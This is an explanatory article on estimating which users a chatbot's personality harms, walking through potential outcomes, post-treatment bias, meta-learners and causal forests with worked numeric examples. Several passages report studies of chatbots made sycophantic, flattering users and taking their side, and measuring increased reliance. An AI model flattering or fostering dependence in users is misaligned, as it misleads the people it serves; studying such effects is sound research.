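# Estimating which users a chatbot's personality helps or harms, with causal forests and meta-learners

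## Background: what a conditional effect of a chatbot's personality is

A chatbot's personality is the way it responds, including how warm it is, how readily it agrees with users and how much it seeks a relationship with them. Developers can set each of these traits, and a change to one can reach every user at once. The same change may suit most users and harm a few. Statisticians describe such differences with conditional effects. A trait's conditional effect is its average effect on users who share certain characteristics, such as age, loneliness or habits of AI use, measured before they use the chatbot. Researchers in medicine, economics and political science have long estimated conditional effects of other treatments, such as drugs, reminder letters and campaign speeches.

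The cleanest evidence comes from randomized experiments. Researchers recruit users, randomly assign each one a version of a chatbot, and compare an outcome across the versions, or arms. Ideally the arms differ in a single trait. The simplest way to produce the difference is a system prompt, a standing instruction that the user does not see. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) used one to give some of its 199 participants a "warm, friendly assistant" that often used emojis, while the others got the model's default manner. The study recorded how often people adopted the chatbot's answers to factual questions, including deliberately wrong ones. Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the wanted manner, builds the trait into the model itself. A third tool is the steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers added to the model's internal activations while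 it runs. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) used one in a month-long trial with 2,028 British adults.

Studies differ in the outcomes they measure as much as in their methods. Kirk and colleagues asked their participants about reliance and mood on scales from 0 to 100. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, looked at choices. Their 1,500 participants did tasks such as dividing money or forecasting the stock market, with no chatbot, a standard one, or one prompted to be more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter users and take their side. When a task had a correct answer, the researchers could measure decision quality directly.

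### Two scores for each user, one of them missing

Picture two scores for every user in a trial. Y(1) is the reliance score the user would have after a month with a warm assistant, and Y(0) is the score the same user would have after the same month with a plain one. These are the user's potential outcomes. The effect of warmth on that user is Y(1) − Y(0). The average effect is the mean of this difference over all users, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E stands for the mean. If X stands for the characteristics measured beforehand, the conditional effect for users with characteristics x is

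τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x].

Suppose a trial gives 1,000 users a warm assistant and another 1,000 a plain one. The outcome is a reliance score from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 20, and higher scores mean more reliance on the assistant. One user in twenty is vulnerable, say because of severe loneliness reported in a survey before the trial. Warmth raises the scores of vulnerable users by 10 points on average and everyone else's by 2. The average effect is then 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 2 = 2.4 points. The interaction, which is the difference between the effect on vulnerable users and the effect on everyone else, is 8 points.

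The average effect of 2.4 points is realistic, since Kirk and colleagues found that relationship-seeking models raised reliance by 2.71 points compared with relationship-avoiding ones. It is only about an eighth of a standard deviation, so a developer who saw only the average might well call warmth harmless, even though the effect on vulnerable users is half a standard deviation. The invented trial has only about 50 vulnerable users in each arm, which limits its power, the chance of detecting a difference that exists. *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects* (2020) gives a more extreme example, a drug that cures 70% of patients and makes the other 30% much worse. The drug's average effect is positive, but it's still unclear whether a regulator should approve it.

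Researchers can observe only one of each user's two scores. For a user in the warm arm, they see Y(1) and never learn Y(0). Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and *Causal Foundation Models* (2026) sets out the average and the conditional effect in response to it. Letting each user try both versions does not fully solve the problem, because using the first version changes the person who then tries the second. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, relationship-seeking models were 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth.

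Randomization gets round it for groups. Let T be 1 for users in the warm arm and 0 for users in the plain arm, and let Y be the score a user actually shows. Then, among users with characteristics x,

E[Y | T = 1, X = x] − E[Y | T = 0, X = x]
= E[Y(1) | T = 1, X = x] − E[Y(0) | T = 0, X = x]
= E[Y(1) | X = x] − E[Y(0) | X = x] = τ(x).

The first step only restates that we observe Y(1) for users in the warm arm and Y(0) for users in the plain arm. The second step holds because users were assigned to arms at random, independently of their characteristics and their two potential scores. The vulnerable users in each arm are therefore a random sample of all the vulnerable users in the trial, so a simple difference in means within the group estimates τ(x) without bias. For this to hold, both arms must include users from the group, and one user's arm must not affect another user's score.

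A conditional effect is still an average. *Preference-based Conditional Treatment Effects and Policy Learning* (2026) includes a lemma stating that it equals the mean of the individual effects among people with the same X. A conditional effect of 2 points could mean that warmth adds 2 points for every such user, or that it adds 12 points for half of them and takes 8 from the other half. The trial can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't show which warm score belongs with which plain score. A richer X narrows the groups, but people within a narrow group may still respond differently. *On the Distinction Between "Conditional Average Treatment Effects" (CATE) and "Individual Treatment Effects" (ITE)* (2021) objects that many methods presented as estimating "individual treatment effects" in fact estimate conditional averages.

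### Why the characteristics must come from before the trial

The second step of the derivation fails if the chatbot can change X. Suppose the researchers ask about loneliness at the end of the month instead of the beginning, and then compare the arms among users who say they are lonely. Suppose also that warmth adds 2 points of reliance for everybody, so there is no vulnerable group. Half the users are withdrawn and would score 60 for reliance with the plain assistant, and half are sociable and would score 40. After a month with the plain assistant, all the withdrawn users and half the sociable ones report loneliness, and their mean reliance score is 53.3. The warm assistant cheers up the sociable users, so only the withdrawn ones still report loneliness, and their mean is 62. The estimated effect is therefore 8.7 points among lonely users and the correct 2 points among the others. This difference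 wrongly suggests that lonely users are more vulnerable, and it is nearly as large as the real interaction in the invented trial.

Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, work through the algebra behind such cases. Sorting users by something the treatment can alter makes the experiment's arms differ on everything connected with it, including things nobody measured. The resulting bias can be any size and in either direction, and a larger sample doesn't reduce it. Of 75 experimental studies they reviewed from three leading political science journals between 2012 and 2014, 35 sorted participants, dropped them or adjusted the results using a variable the treatment could alter.

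Yazan and colleagues measured trust in chatbots and chatbot literacy after the task, but entered both in their models as stable traits of the participants, alongside the chatbot's warmth. By then, each participant had used a warm or neutral chatbot that was wrong about half the time. If the warm voice raised trust, controlling for trust distorts the estimated effect of warmth. Prior trust may drive the decision to check an answer, as they conclude, but catching the chatbot in an error could also have lowered trust. They also excluded people who both finished unusually fast and agreed with the chatbot on every question, even though agreement was one of their outcomes.

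Asking questions before the treatment can also bias the results. A question about loneliness just before a conversation with a warm assistant may change how a person responds to the warmth. Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*, call this priming bias. They show that in the worst case, without assumptions about how priming works, the interaction among unprimed people for a yes-or-no outcome could lie anywhere between −2 and 2, the full possible range. One remedy they analyze is to randomize whether people answer the questions before or after the treatment.

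The worst case seems unlikely in chatbot trials. Blackwell and colleagues cite experiments in which it made little difference whether the questions came just before the treatment or in an earlier survey, though they also cite priming that lasted for weeks. In a trial with a month of daily conversations, a few questions in a sign-up survey probably have little influence. Measuring loneliness after the conversations is a much greater risk.

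### Who scores worst, who is affected most, who is better off

The users with the worst scores are not necessarily the ones a chatbot's personality affects most. Suppose that vulnerable users in the invented trial average 40 points of reliance with the plain assistant and 50 with the warm one, while the other users average 50 and 52. Warmth then raises reliance by 10 points among vulnerable users and by only 2 among the others, but the vulnerable users have lower scores in both arms. A developer who looked for heavy reliance would miss the users whom warmth affects most. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction in medical terms. Prognosis is the level of the outcome under a reference condition, and a group with a poor prognosis need not be one in which the treatment has an unusual effect.

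The mistake has led to poor results outside AI. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (2023), a field experiment on reminding students to renew their financial aid, compares two ways to choose whom to remind. The intuitive rule puts the students least likely to renew first, since they have the most room to improve. It did significantly worse than a rule based on the reminder's estimated effect on each student, an outcome the paper describes as "exactly the opposite of the desired effect".

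Levels are still useful, because effects are much harder to estimate. In *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024), choosing people by their effects beat choosing them by their risk in nearly every scenario, but only in simulations with a more accurate estimator of effects. Real datasets often contained too little information to tell who would benefit, which helps explain why officials still choose people by risk.

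Deciding who should get which version also requires weighing the effects on different outcomes. In the invented trial, warmth raises reliance in both groups, so if reliance were all that mattered and more of it were bad, everyone would be better off with the plain assistant. But warmth can also affect mood. Kirk and colleagues found that people felt about 2.5 points better after talking to relationship-seeking models than after talking to relationship-avoiding ones. A developer might accept 2 points of extra reliance for a gain like that but not 10, and so give the warm version to most users and the plain one to vulnerable users. The trial can provide estimates of the effect on each outcome, but someone has to judge how much extra reliance a better mood is worth and defend that judgement.

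### What "the effect of warmth" means when every conversation differs

A warm chatbot is warmer to some users than to others, because the user writes half the conversation. *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) gives the example of a 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll, both assigned to a rude chatbot. The therapist calms the exchange down and has a fairly civil conversation. The troll answers with an insult, and the exchange escalates. Both are in the same arm but receive different treatments, and whatever made their conversations differ may also affect their answers to the survey afterwards.

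Fresh and Shin therefore separate several effects that researchers tend to run together. The effect of assignment is the effect of being assigned to one arm instead of the other, including everything that comes with being in that arm. The effect of the policy is narrower. A policy is the rule that turns the conversation so far into the chatbot's next message, and its effect is the change in outcomes if a developer deploys one such rule in place of another. A prompt, fine-tuning or a setting such as the randomness of the model's output can define a policy. Randomization identifies both effects, provided the policy stays the same throughout the trial. If the company updates the model halfway, or the chatbot learns from earlier participants, the trial no longer tests a single policy.

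The effect of the trait as delivered is the effect of the warmth that actually appeared in the transcript. Randomization alone does not identify this effect, partly because users influence how warm the model is. A user who confides a great deal may draw more warmth out of the model, but might have come to rely on any assistant. Comparing warm transcripts with cool ones would wrongly attribute that reliance to the warmth.

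The other reason is that changing one trait tends to change others. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated chatbots built to be high or low in sycophancy. The two kinds differed by 2.17 standard deviations in uncritical agreement, 1.85 in obsequiousness and only 0.46 in excitement. When Kirk and colleagues gave their steered model a standard test of sycophancy, its score rose from 36.9% at the most relationship-avoiding setting to 88.6% at the most relationship-seeking one (the trial itself used a narrower range of settings). So an effect of "relationship-seeking" on reliance may partly be an effect of sycophancy.

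The better trials measure how strongly each chatbot showed the intended personality. Conlon and Schwardmann had a language model rate their transcripts. Their standard chatbot was already sycophantic: it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it favoured the user's initial leaning, compared with 59 points for the sycophantic version. Participants in the study by Yazan and colleagues rated the warm chatbot 5.66 out of 7 for warmth and the neutral one 4.78, so even the neutral one seemed fairly warm. A small effect in such a trial may reflect a small difference between the chatbots.

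Measuring the delivered trait does not make it randomized, though. Fresh and Shin consider using the assignment as an instrument, a source of variation in warmth that the user did not create. This recovers the effect of warmth for users whose conversations the assignment made warmer, provided that the assignment affected the outcome only through warmth. That is a strong assumption, because changing one trait tends to change others. Keeping the delivered trait closer to the assigned one helps a little. When Kirk and colleagues simulated users who demanded a change of manner, prompted models shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale, while steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

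To decide which users should get which personality, a developer needs to estimate the effect of the policy, because the policy is what the developer can choose. The 10 and the 2 in the invented trial are conditional effects of this kind. They don't explain why the vulnerable users gain 10 points. These users may draw more warmth out of the same assistant, or the same amount of warmth may affect them more. A developer needs to know which explanation is right to repair the warm version, but not to choose between the two versions. Splitting users by how warm or how long their conversations were won't answer the question, because the chatbot helped to produce both. The comparison would go wrong in the same way as the one based on loneliness at the end of the month.

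## Meta-learners: building effect estimates from ordinary prediction models

Ordinary prediction models learn from examples that include the answer. Given the characteristics and reliance scores of a few thousand users, a model can predict the scores of new ones. No such examples exist for effects, because a user's effect is the difference between two scores and one of them is always missing. A meta-learner instead divides the problem into prediction tasks that ordinary models can handle, then combines the predictions into an estimate of the conditional effect, τ(x). Künzel, Sekhon and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning*, analyzed two existing meta-learners, the S-learner and the T-learner, and introduced a third, the X-learner. The prediction model used within a meta-learner is called its base learner, and it can be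 a linear regression, a neural network or a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

The function μ₁(x) is the mean score of warm-arm users with characteristics x, and μ₀(x) is the mean score of plain-arm users with the same characteristics. In a randomized trial, τ(x) = μ₁(x) − μ₀(x). A hat, as in μ̂₁(x), marks an estimate.

### One model for everyone, or one for each arm

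The S-learner ("S" for single) fits one model, μ̂(x, t), to all users in the trial, with the arm t as one more input alongside loneliness, age and the rest. The analyst then obtains two predictions for users with characteristics x, one with the arm set to warm and one with it set to plain, and subtracts:

τ̂_S(x) = μ̂(x, 1) − μ̂(x, 0).

The single model uses data from every user, which is valuable in a small trial. *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (2025) points out that the two predictions also share the same noise, which can reduce the variance of the estimate.

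The arm is usually a weak predictor of scores. In the invented trial with an average effect of 2.4 points and a standard deviation of 20, it accounts for less than half a percent of the variation in scores. A decision tree repeatedly splits users by whichever variable most improves its predictions, and that is often not the arm. A tree that never splits on the arm makes the same prediction for both versions, so its estimated effect is zero. Averaging such trees with others pulls the forest's estimates towards zero. A linear regression, by contrast, estimates the same effect for everyone unless it includes terms that multiply the arm by user characteristics.

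Künzel and colleagues saw this shrinkage in data from a real experiment, in which canvassers held ten-minute conversations meant to reduce prejudice against transgender people. The final sample had only 501 people, and the 26 characteristics measured beforehand predicted later attitudes very well. The trial's average effect was 0.22 on a tolerance scale, three times its standard error. The S-learner's estimates averaged much less, and almost none differed significantly from zero. Künzel and colleagues inspected 100,000 of its trees and found that they very rarely split on which arm a person was in. An average so far below the trial's own is good evidence of bias, even though the true conditional effects in this experiment are unknown.

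The T-learner ("T" for two) avoids this problem by fitting a separate model in each arm:

τ̂_T(x) = μ̂₁(x) − μ̂₀(x).

Because the T-learner fits a separate model for each arm, the arm can no longer drop out of the prediction. But the estimated effect includes the difference between the two models' errors. If the warm-arm model is 3 points too high for some users and the plain-arm model is 2 points too low, the T-learner's estimate of the effect of warmth on those users is 5 points too high.

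Errors of this kind are likely when the arms differ in size. Nie and Wager (2017), in *Quasi-Oracle Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, describe the problem for the lasso, a linear regression that shrinks its coefficients towards zero and drops the weakest. Suppose each extra point of loneliness raises reliance by 3 points in both arms, so loneliness does not moderate the effect of warmth. A lasso fitted to a small warm arm might shrink that coefficient to 1, while one fitted to a large plain arm shrinks it only to 2.8. The T-learner would then estimate a weaker effect of warmth on lonelier users, only because the coefficient was shrunk more in the warm arm.

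*Optimal Doubly Robust Estimation of Heterogeneous Causal Effects* (Kennedy, 2020) shows the same failure in a simulation of 1,000 people. Their scores followed the same jagged curve in both arms, so the true effect was zero everywhere. Treated people were scarce on one side of the curve and untreated people on the other, so the method smoothed the two arms differently. Subtracting one smoothed curve from the other gave an estimated effect that rose and fell across the range.

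The two recipes show a trade-off that Bi and colleagues find throughout the study of group differences. Too much pooling biases the estimates, and too little makes them unstable.

### A cautious rollout and the X-learner

A company unsure about warmth might give the warm version to only a few users at first. Suppose it randomly assigns 1,800 users to the plain version and 200 to the warm one. Each user has a vulnerability score v from 0 to 10, measured by a survey beforehand. The mean reliance score is 30 + 0.2v² in the plain arm, and the true effect of warmth on that score is 1 + v. At v = 9, the plain mean is 46.2, the warm mean is 56.2 and the effect is 10 points.

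The plain arm has enough users to trace the curve, so assume that its model is exactly right. The warm-arm model has only 200 users to learn from. Suppose it is a small decision tree that puts everyone with v between 6 and 10 into one group and predicts the group's mean. If the users are spread evenly over the scale, the group has about 80 members, and the model predicts about 52.2 at v = 9 instead of the correct 56.2. The T-learner then estimates an effect of 52.2 − 46.2 = 6 points instead of 10, so the company underestimates the effect on its most vulnerable users by 40%.

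The X-learner starts with the same two models but uses them differently.

1. Fit μ̂₀ in the plain arm and μ̂₁ in the warm arm, as the T-learner does.
2. Impute an effect for every user, by comparing the user's actual score with the other arm's prediction. For a warm user this is D¹ = Y − μ̂₀(X). For a plain user it is D⁰ = μ̂₁(X) − Y.
3. Regress D¹ on X among the warm users to get τ̂₁(x), and D⁰ on X among the plain users to get τ̂₀(x).
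4. Combine the two with a weight g(x) between 0 and 1:

τ̂_X(x) = g(x) τ̂₀(x) + (1 − g(x)) τ̂₁(x).

Künzel and colleagues recommend setting g(x) to the probability that a user with characteristics x is in the treated arm, here 0.1. The fit based on the 200 warm users then gets a weight of 0.9, despite the smaller sample, because their imputed effects rely on the good plain-arm model, while those of the 1,800 plain users rely on the poor warm-arm model.

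At v = 9, the warm users' imputed effects average 56.2 − 46.2 = 10, and the plain users' imputed effects average 52.2 − 46.2 = 6. The X-learner's estimate is therefore 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6.

That result depends on the perfect plain-arm model and on regressions in step 3 that reproduce the average imputed effect at v = 9. For the warm users, a straight line is enough because the true effect is linear in v. If the analyst instead used the coarse tree again, it would assign everyone with v between 6 and 10 their average effect of 9, and the combined estimate would be 8.7. That is still more accurate than the T-learner's estimate, because the effect varies much less within the group than the scores do. The X-learner helps most when the effects follow a simpler pattern than the scores used to calculate them.

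The calculation also leaves out random variation in scores. If scores vary around their means with a standard deviation of 20, a straight line fitted to 200 warm users has a standard error of about 2.4 points at v = 9, an error that would remain even if the plain-arm model were perfect.

The X-learner also protects mainly against errors in the smaller arm's model. Let δ₁ be the error of the warm-arm model at x and δ₀ the error of the plain-arm model. If the step 3 regressions are accurate, the T-learner's error is δ₁ − δ₀ and the X-learner's is gδ₁ − (1 − g)δ₀. With g = 0.1, nine tenths of any error in the plain-arm model carries over into the X-learner's estimate. With equal arms, half of each model's error carries over.

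The X-learner and the T-learner give the same answer in the simplest analyses. Suppose X is a single yes/no variable, such as whether a user reported severe loneliness, and the models are group means. Among lonely users, each warm user's imputed effect is their own score minus the plain group's mean, and these effects average out to the difference between the two group means. The plain users' imputed effects average out to the same number, so the weights make no difference and both learners give the simple difference in means. The choice of learner begins to matter when researchers have many characteristics, or continuous ones, and must rely on models to interpolate between users.

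### Using the known assignment probabilities

In a randomized trial, researchers know each user's probability of getting the warm version, usually written e(x). In the rollout, it is 0.1 for everyone. Two other methods make better use of this probability than the X-learner does.

Nie and Wager's R-learner starts from m(x), the mean score of users with characteristics x whichever arm they are in. A warm user's score exceeds m(x) by (1 − e)τ(x) on average, and a plain user's falls short of it by eτ(x). Both statements fit into one equation, which goes back to the econometrician Peter Robinson in 1988:

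Y − m(X) = (T − e(X)) τ(X) + noise.

The R-learner estimates m with any prediction model, fitted on other users, and then looks for the function τ that minimizes

Σ [ (Y − m̂(X)) − (T − e(X)) τ(X) ]²,

usually with a penalty for complicated functions. At v = 9 in the rollout, m is 47.2. Warm users average 9 points above it and plain users 1 point below, and the gap is the effect of 10. If m̂ is 4 points too low, the warm users appear 13 points above it and the plain users 3 points above it. The gap is still 10.

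Kennedy's DR-learner (for "doubly robust") keeps separate models for the two arms but corrects them with the actual scores. It gives each user a pseudo-outcome,

φ = μ̂₁(X) − μ̂₀(X) + [(T − e(X)) / (e(X)(1 − e(X)))] × (Y − μ̂_T(X)),

where μ̂_T is the model for the user's own arm, and then regresses φ on X. With the poor warm-arm model of the rollout, the uncorrected difference at v = 9 is 6. Plain users' scores match their model on average, so their pseudo-outcomes average 6. Warm users score 4 points above their model, and the formula divides this by 0.1, so theirs average 6 + 40 = 46. One user in ten is warm, and the overall average is 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 46 = 10.

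Here are the estimates of the 10-point effect at v = 9, again leaving out chance and assuming accurate second-stage regressions:

| Recipe | 200 warm, 1,800 plain; warm-arm model 4 points too low | 200 warm, 1,800 plain; plain-arm model 4 points too low | 1,000 in each arm; warm-arm model 4 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-learner | 6 | 14 | 6 |
| X-learner | 9.6 | 13.6 | 8 |
| R-learner and DR-learner | 10 | 10 | 10 |

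Outside experiments, researchers must estimate e(x) from data, and errors in that estimate can bias both methods. In a trial, they can use the known value. The DR-learner's pseudo-outcomes then average to the true effect even if the outcome models are bad, as long as researchers fit those models on different users. The outcome models still improve precision. In Kennedy's jagged-curve example, weighting the raw scores by the known probabilities removed most of the T-learner's bias, and adding outcome models cut the variance by a further factor of nearly 20. When everyone has the same assignment probability, as in many trials, the R-learner and the DR-learner coincide, according to *Robust estimation of heterogeneous treatment effects in randomized trials leveraging external data* (2025).

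The corrections can allow a few unusual users in a small arm to swing the estimates. A warm user who scores 40 points above the model's prediction gets a pseudo-outcome of around 400, on a scale that ends at 100. Fitting the outcome models on separate users also leaves fewer users for each step. With 200 warm users, an even split leaves 100 for the warm-arm model and 100 for the second-stage regression. To reduce this loss, analysts can swap the subsamples and average the results, which is called cross-fitting.

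### What the theorems establish

Künzel and colleagues compared how fast the error of each recipe falls as a trial grows. Let m be the number of plain users and n the number of warm ones. Suppose the best available method can estimate the mean score in each arm with a mean squared error that falls as the number of users to the power −a. For a function of one characteristic with no sudden jumps (strictly, one with a bounded slope), a is 2/3. The T-learner's error then falls as

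m^(−a) + n^(−a),

and in general no choice of base learner can make it fall faster. If the effect itself is linear in X and the analyst fits it with ordinary linear regression, putting all the weight on the warm users (g = 0), the X-learner's error is at most a constant times

m^(−a) + n^(−1).

This theorem covers the rollout, where the scores follow a curve and the effect is a straight line. If the number of plain users, m, grows at least as fast as n^(1/a), or n^1.5 in this case, going from 200 warm users to 2,000 would cut the bound on the X-learner's error by a factor of 10, but the T-learner's by only about 4.6. The theorem contains unknown constants, so a company can't use it to determine whether 1,800 plain users are enough for 200 warm ones. Künzel and colleagues conjecture that the X-learner's advantage holds for other simple effects but have not proved it. They show that the two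 learners achieve the same rate if the effect can be as irregular as the scores.

Kennedy later proved a more general result, which holds for nearly any base learner. The DR-learner's mean squared error is at most a constant times the sum of two terms. The first is the error of a hypothetical regression on users' true individual effects. The second is the error in the estimated assignment probabilities multiplied by the error of the outcome models, which is zero in a trial because the probabilities are known. When one arm is small, the constant can be large, so the estimates can still be very noisy.

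Nie and Wager proved a similar result for a version of the R-learner based on penalized kernel regression. They also showed that the X-learner has no such guarantee. To do this, they shifted the plain-arm model down by a tiny amount and the warm-arm model up by the same amount. The X-learner's estimate then moves up by exactly that amount, which can be enough to slow its convergence. This is consistent with the earlier theorem because, as Nie and Wager note, the R-learner and the X-learner are roughly the same procedure when one arm is far larger than the other.

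### Which recipe does best in practice

Simulations let researchers compare estimates with effects they chose. Künzel and colleagues ran six, with both random forests and BART (a method that adds up many small trees) as base learners. The X-learner was far ahead in a simulation where only 1% of people received the treatment, and where the scores depended on 20 characteristics but the effect depended on one. When the two arms followed unrelated functions, the T-learner did very well, since neither arm held any information about the other. When the effect was zero for everyone, the S-learner did best and the X-learner did better than the T-learner. The X-learner was never the worst, and Künzel and colleagues recommend it unless researchers strongly believe that most effects are zero.

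Künzel and colleagues found much the same in a trial of letters that pressed Americans to vote, with 38,218 people in the treated arm and 191,243 in the control arm. On the full data the methods hardly differed, and the estimates of the S-learner and the T-learner had a correlation of 0.99. The researchers then drew much smaller samples, more like those in most chatbot trials, from a simulated copy of the data. In these samples the X-learner was the most accurate and the T-learner the least.

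In Kennedy's simulations, the DR-learner did better than the X-learner, which did better than the T-learner. Both of his designs had a true effect of zero and assignment probabilities that varied from person to person, which suits the DR-learner better than a simple 50:50 trial would. Nie and Wager's simulations are more informative about such trials, because one of their four designs is randomized. The R-learner stood out in two designs without randomization, where it had to remove the influence of other variables. In the randomized trial, with 500 or 1,000 people, randomization had already removed most of that influence, so the R-learner had less of an advantage. Every method did reasonably well there, and the S-, X- and R-learners did best when the lasso was the base learner.

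The largest recent comparison casts doubt on all such rankings. *Real vs. Semi-Simulated* (Panagopoulos, 2026) tested 19 methods on five real datasets and 112 semi-simulated ones, which combine real characteristics with invented outcomes. On the semi-simulated data, judged against the known effects, the X-learner with boosted trees ranked first and the T-learner second. (Boosting builds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it.) On the real data, the S-learner with boosted trees ranked first, followed by versions of the R- and DR-learners, and no method was in the top three on both kinds of data.

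Neither list is conclusive. A hundred of the semi-simulated datasets are versions of the same study of 747 people. The real datasets come mostly from marketing, and since nobody knows their true effects, Panagopoulos used indirect measures, such as whether the fifth of people with the largest predicted effects showed a large difference between the arms. On both kinds of data, though, a good base learner matters a great deal. Simple recipes with boosted trees took the top three places overall, ahead of neural networks designed for estimating effects.

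Base learners keep improving. A recent example is TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on about 130 million synthetic tables so that it can make predictions from a new table without further training. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *TabPFN: One Model to Rule Them All?*, found that a simple application of it sometimes beat a specialized method for estimating conditional effects. But a strong base learner cannot make up for a lack of data. Aguilar, Klippert and colleagues (2026), in *Dirichlet-Tree Allocation Priors for Bayesian Causal Forests*, warn that the R-, T- and S-learners can all struggle in small samples, and that many trials are too small to detect differences in effects.

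*A Guide to Estimating Conditional Average Treatment Effects in Competing Risks Settings* (2026) combines six meta-learners with different base learners to produce 26 algorithms. A researcher who tried them all on one chatbot trial could probably find a vulnerable group in at least one set of results, so it is safer to choose the algorithm before seeing the outcomes, or to compare candidates on held-out data.

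Held-out data give only a weak signal of which method is better, though. Nie and Wager took a trial of phone calls urging people to vote, in which the calls had no detectable effect, and added a known artificial effect. They then fitted the R-learner with a lasso and with boosting, using 100,000 people. On held-out data, the R-learner's own measure of error was 0.1781 for the lasso and 0.1783 for boosting, but boosting's mean squared error against the true effects was 2.6 times the lasso's. The held-out comparison favored the better method, but it used far more data than any of the chatbot trials described so far. The result also suggests using a flexible model for the scores and a simple one for the effect by default.

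### Trials with more than two personalities

A trial may compare a plain chatbot with a warm one and a reserved one. Number the arms 0, 1 and 2, with the plain version as 0. The conditional effect of personality k is then

τₖ(x) = E[Y(k) − Y(0) | X = x].

*Comparison of meta-learners for estimating multi-valued treatment heterogeneous effects* (Acharki, Lugo and colleagues, 2022) extends the recipes to more than two arms. The S-learner fits a single model, with the personality as an input, and subtracts the prediction for arm 0, the plain personality, from the prediction for arm k. The T-learner fits one model per arm and computes μ̂ₖ(x) − μ̂₀(x), so each added arm leaves fewer users per model. Every comparison with the plain arm uses the same μ̂₀. If μ̂₀ predicts reliance 4 points too low for some users, the estimated effect of every other personality on their reliance will be 4 points too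 high. The comparison between warm and reserved is unaffected, because μ̂₀ cancels out.

The simplest extension of the X-learner to several arms compares two arms at a time and ignores users in the others. With 1,600 plain users, 200 warm and 200 reserved, comparing warm with plain would use g = 200/1,800, or about 0.11. Acharki and colleagues propose a version that uses all users and needs only one final regression. A user in arm k contributes Y − μ̂₀(X), and a plain user contributes μ̂ₖ(X) − Y. A user in some other arm l contributes μ̂ₖ(X) − μ̂₀(X) + μ̂ₗ(X) − Y, which also averages to τₖ if the models are right.

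The DR-learner extends most easily to more than two arms. Its pseudo-outcome for comparing arm k with the plain chatbot (arm 0) starts with the difference in predictions, μ̂ₖ(X) − μ̂₀(X). Users in arm k also get a correction of +(Y − μ̂ₖ(X))/rₖ, and users in arm 0 get −(Y − μ̂₀(X))/r₀, where rₖ is the known probability of being assigned to arm k. Users in the other arms get no correction.

The R-learner is harder to extend. It now has to find several effect functions at once, by minimizing

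Σ [ (Y − m̂(X)) − Σₖ (1{T = k} − rₖ) τₖ(X) ]²,

where 1{T = k} is 1 for users in arm k and 0 for the rest, and the inner sum leaves out the plain arm. Each user supplies one equation for two or more unknown effects, so a very flexible model can fit the same data equally well with many different answers. Acharki and colleagues report that the R-learner failed in their experiments for this reason. A penalty or a simple form for the effects restores a single answer, and Nie and Wager suggest choosing a penalty that reflects how the arms are related, for instance if they have a natural order.

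Acharki and colleagues advise against merging arms that have a natural order, such as mild, moderate and strong warmth, into one "warm" group. Suppose that mild warmth raises vulnerable users' reliance by 4 points and strong warmth raises it by 10, with equal numbers in each arm. The merged estimate is 7 points, which is wrong for both versions. It would rise if the trial assigned a larger share of users to strong warmth, even if neither chatbot changed.

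### How certain the estimates are

A company deciding whether to withhold warmth from some users needs to know how far off an estimate of 9.6 might be. The usual method is the bootstrap, which means drawing many new samples of users from the trial with replacement, repeating the whole estimation procedure on each, and measuring how much the estimates vary. Künzel and colleagues checked the resulting intervals on a simulated version of the voting-letter data, with 50,000 people for fitting and 2,000 for testing. None of the S-, T- and X-learners produced 95% intervals that contained the true effect 95% of the time. The T-learner came closest, but its intervals were the widest.

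The likely reason is bias. The bootstrap measures how much estimates vary from sample to sample, so it misses errors that are the same in every sample. The X-learner's bias exceeded 15 percentage points for more than 11% of people, in an experiment where the average effect was about 8 percentage points. An attempt to estimate the bias with another round of the bootstrap failed. *A Systematic Review of Conformal Inference Procedures for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2025) still lists uncertainty as an open problem for meta-learners.

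The intervals are least reliable where one arm is empty. In another simulation, Künzel and colleagues put everyone aged 30 to 40 in the control arm, which left no information about the letter's effect on that age group. The intervals for this group should have been very wide, but they were narrower than for everyone else and missed the true effect far more often. A company might easily create the same situation by keeping its most vulnerable users out of the warm arm as a precaution. If nobody with v above 8 gets the warm version, every method in this section will still return an estimate for v = 9, but it will be extrapolated from less vulnerable users.

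## Causal forests: how they work, what is proved and where they fail

The base learners inside an S-, T- or X-learner choose their splits to predict scores, so they may split on a characteristic that predicts reliance well but has nothing to do with the effect of warmth. Each tree in a causal forest instead splits users where their estimated effects differ most, and the forest combines hundreds or thousands of these trees. Wager and Athey (2015), in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, developed the method and proved that, under certain conditions, it gives valid confidence intervals in large samples. Nobody has proved anything comparable for the bootstrap intervals that failed in the tests by Künzel and colleagues.

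### Growing one tree

Return to the invented trial with 1,000 users in each arm, where warmth raises reliance by 10 points for the one user in twenty who is severely lonely and by 2 points for everyone else. The tree starts with all the users in one group. For every characteristic and every possible cut, the algorithm divides the group into a left side L and a right side R, subtracts the plain mean from the warm mean on each side, and computes a score for the split:

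(n_L n_R / n²) × (τ̂_L − τ̂_R)²,

where n_L and n_R are the numbers of users on the two sides and n is their sum. It makes the split with the highest score and then repeats the search within each side until the groups are small. The search is greedy, meaning that it takes the best next split and never goes back to reconsider an earlier one. The final groups are the tree's leaves. The estimated effect for any user is the warm mean minus the plain mean in that user's leaf.

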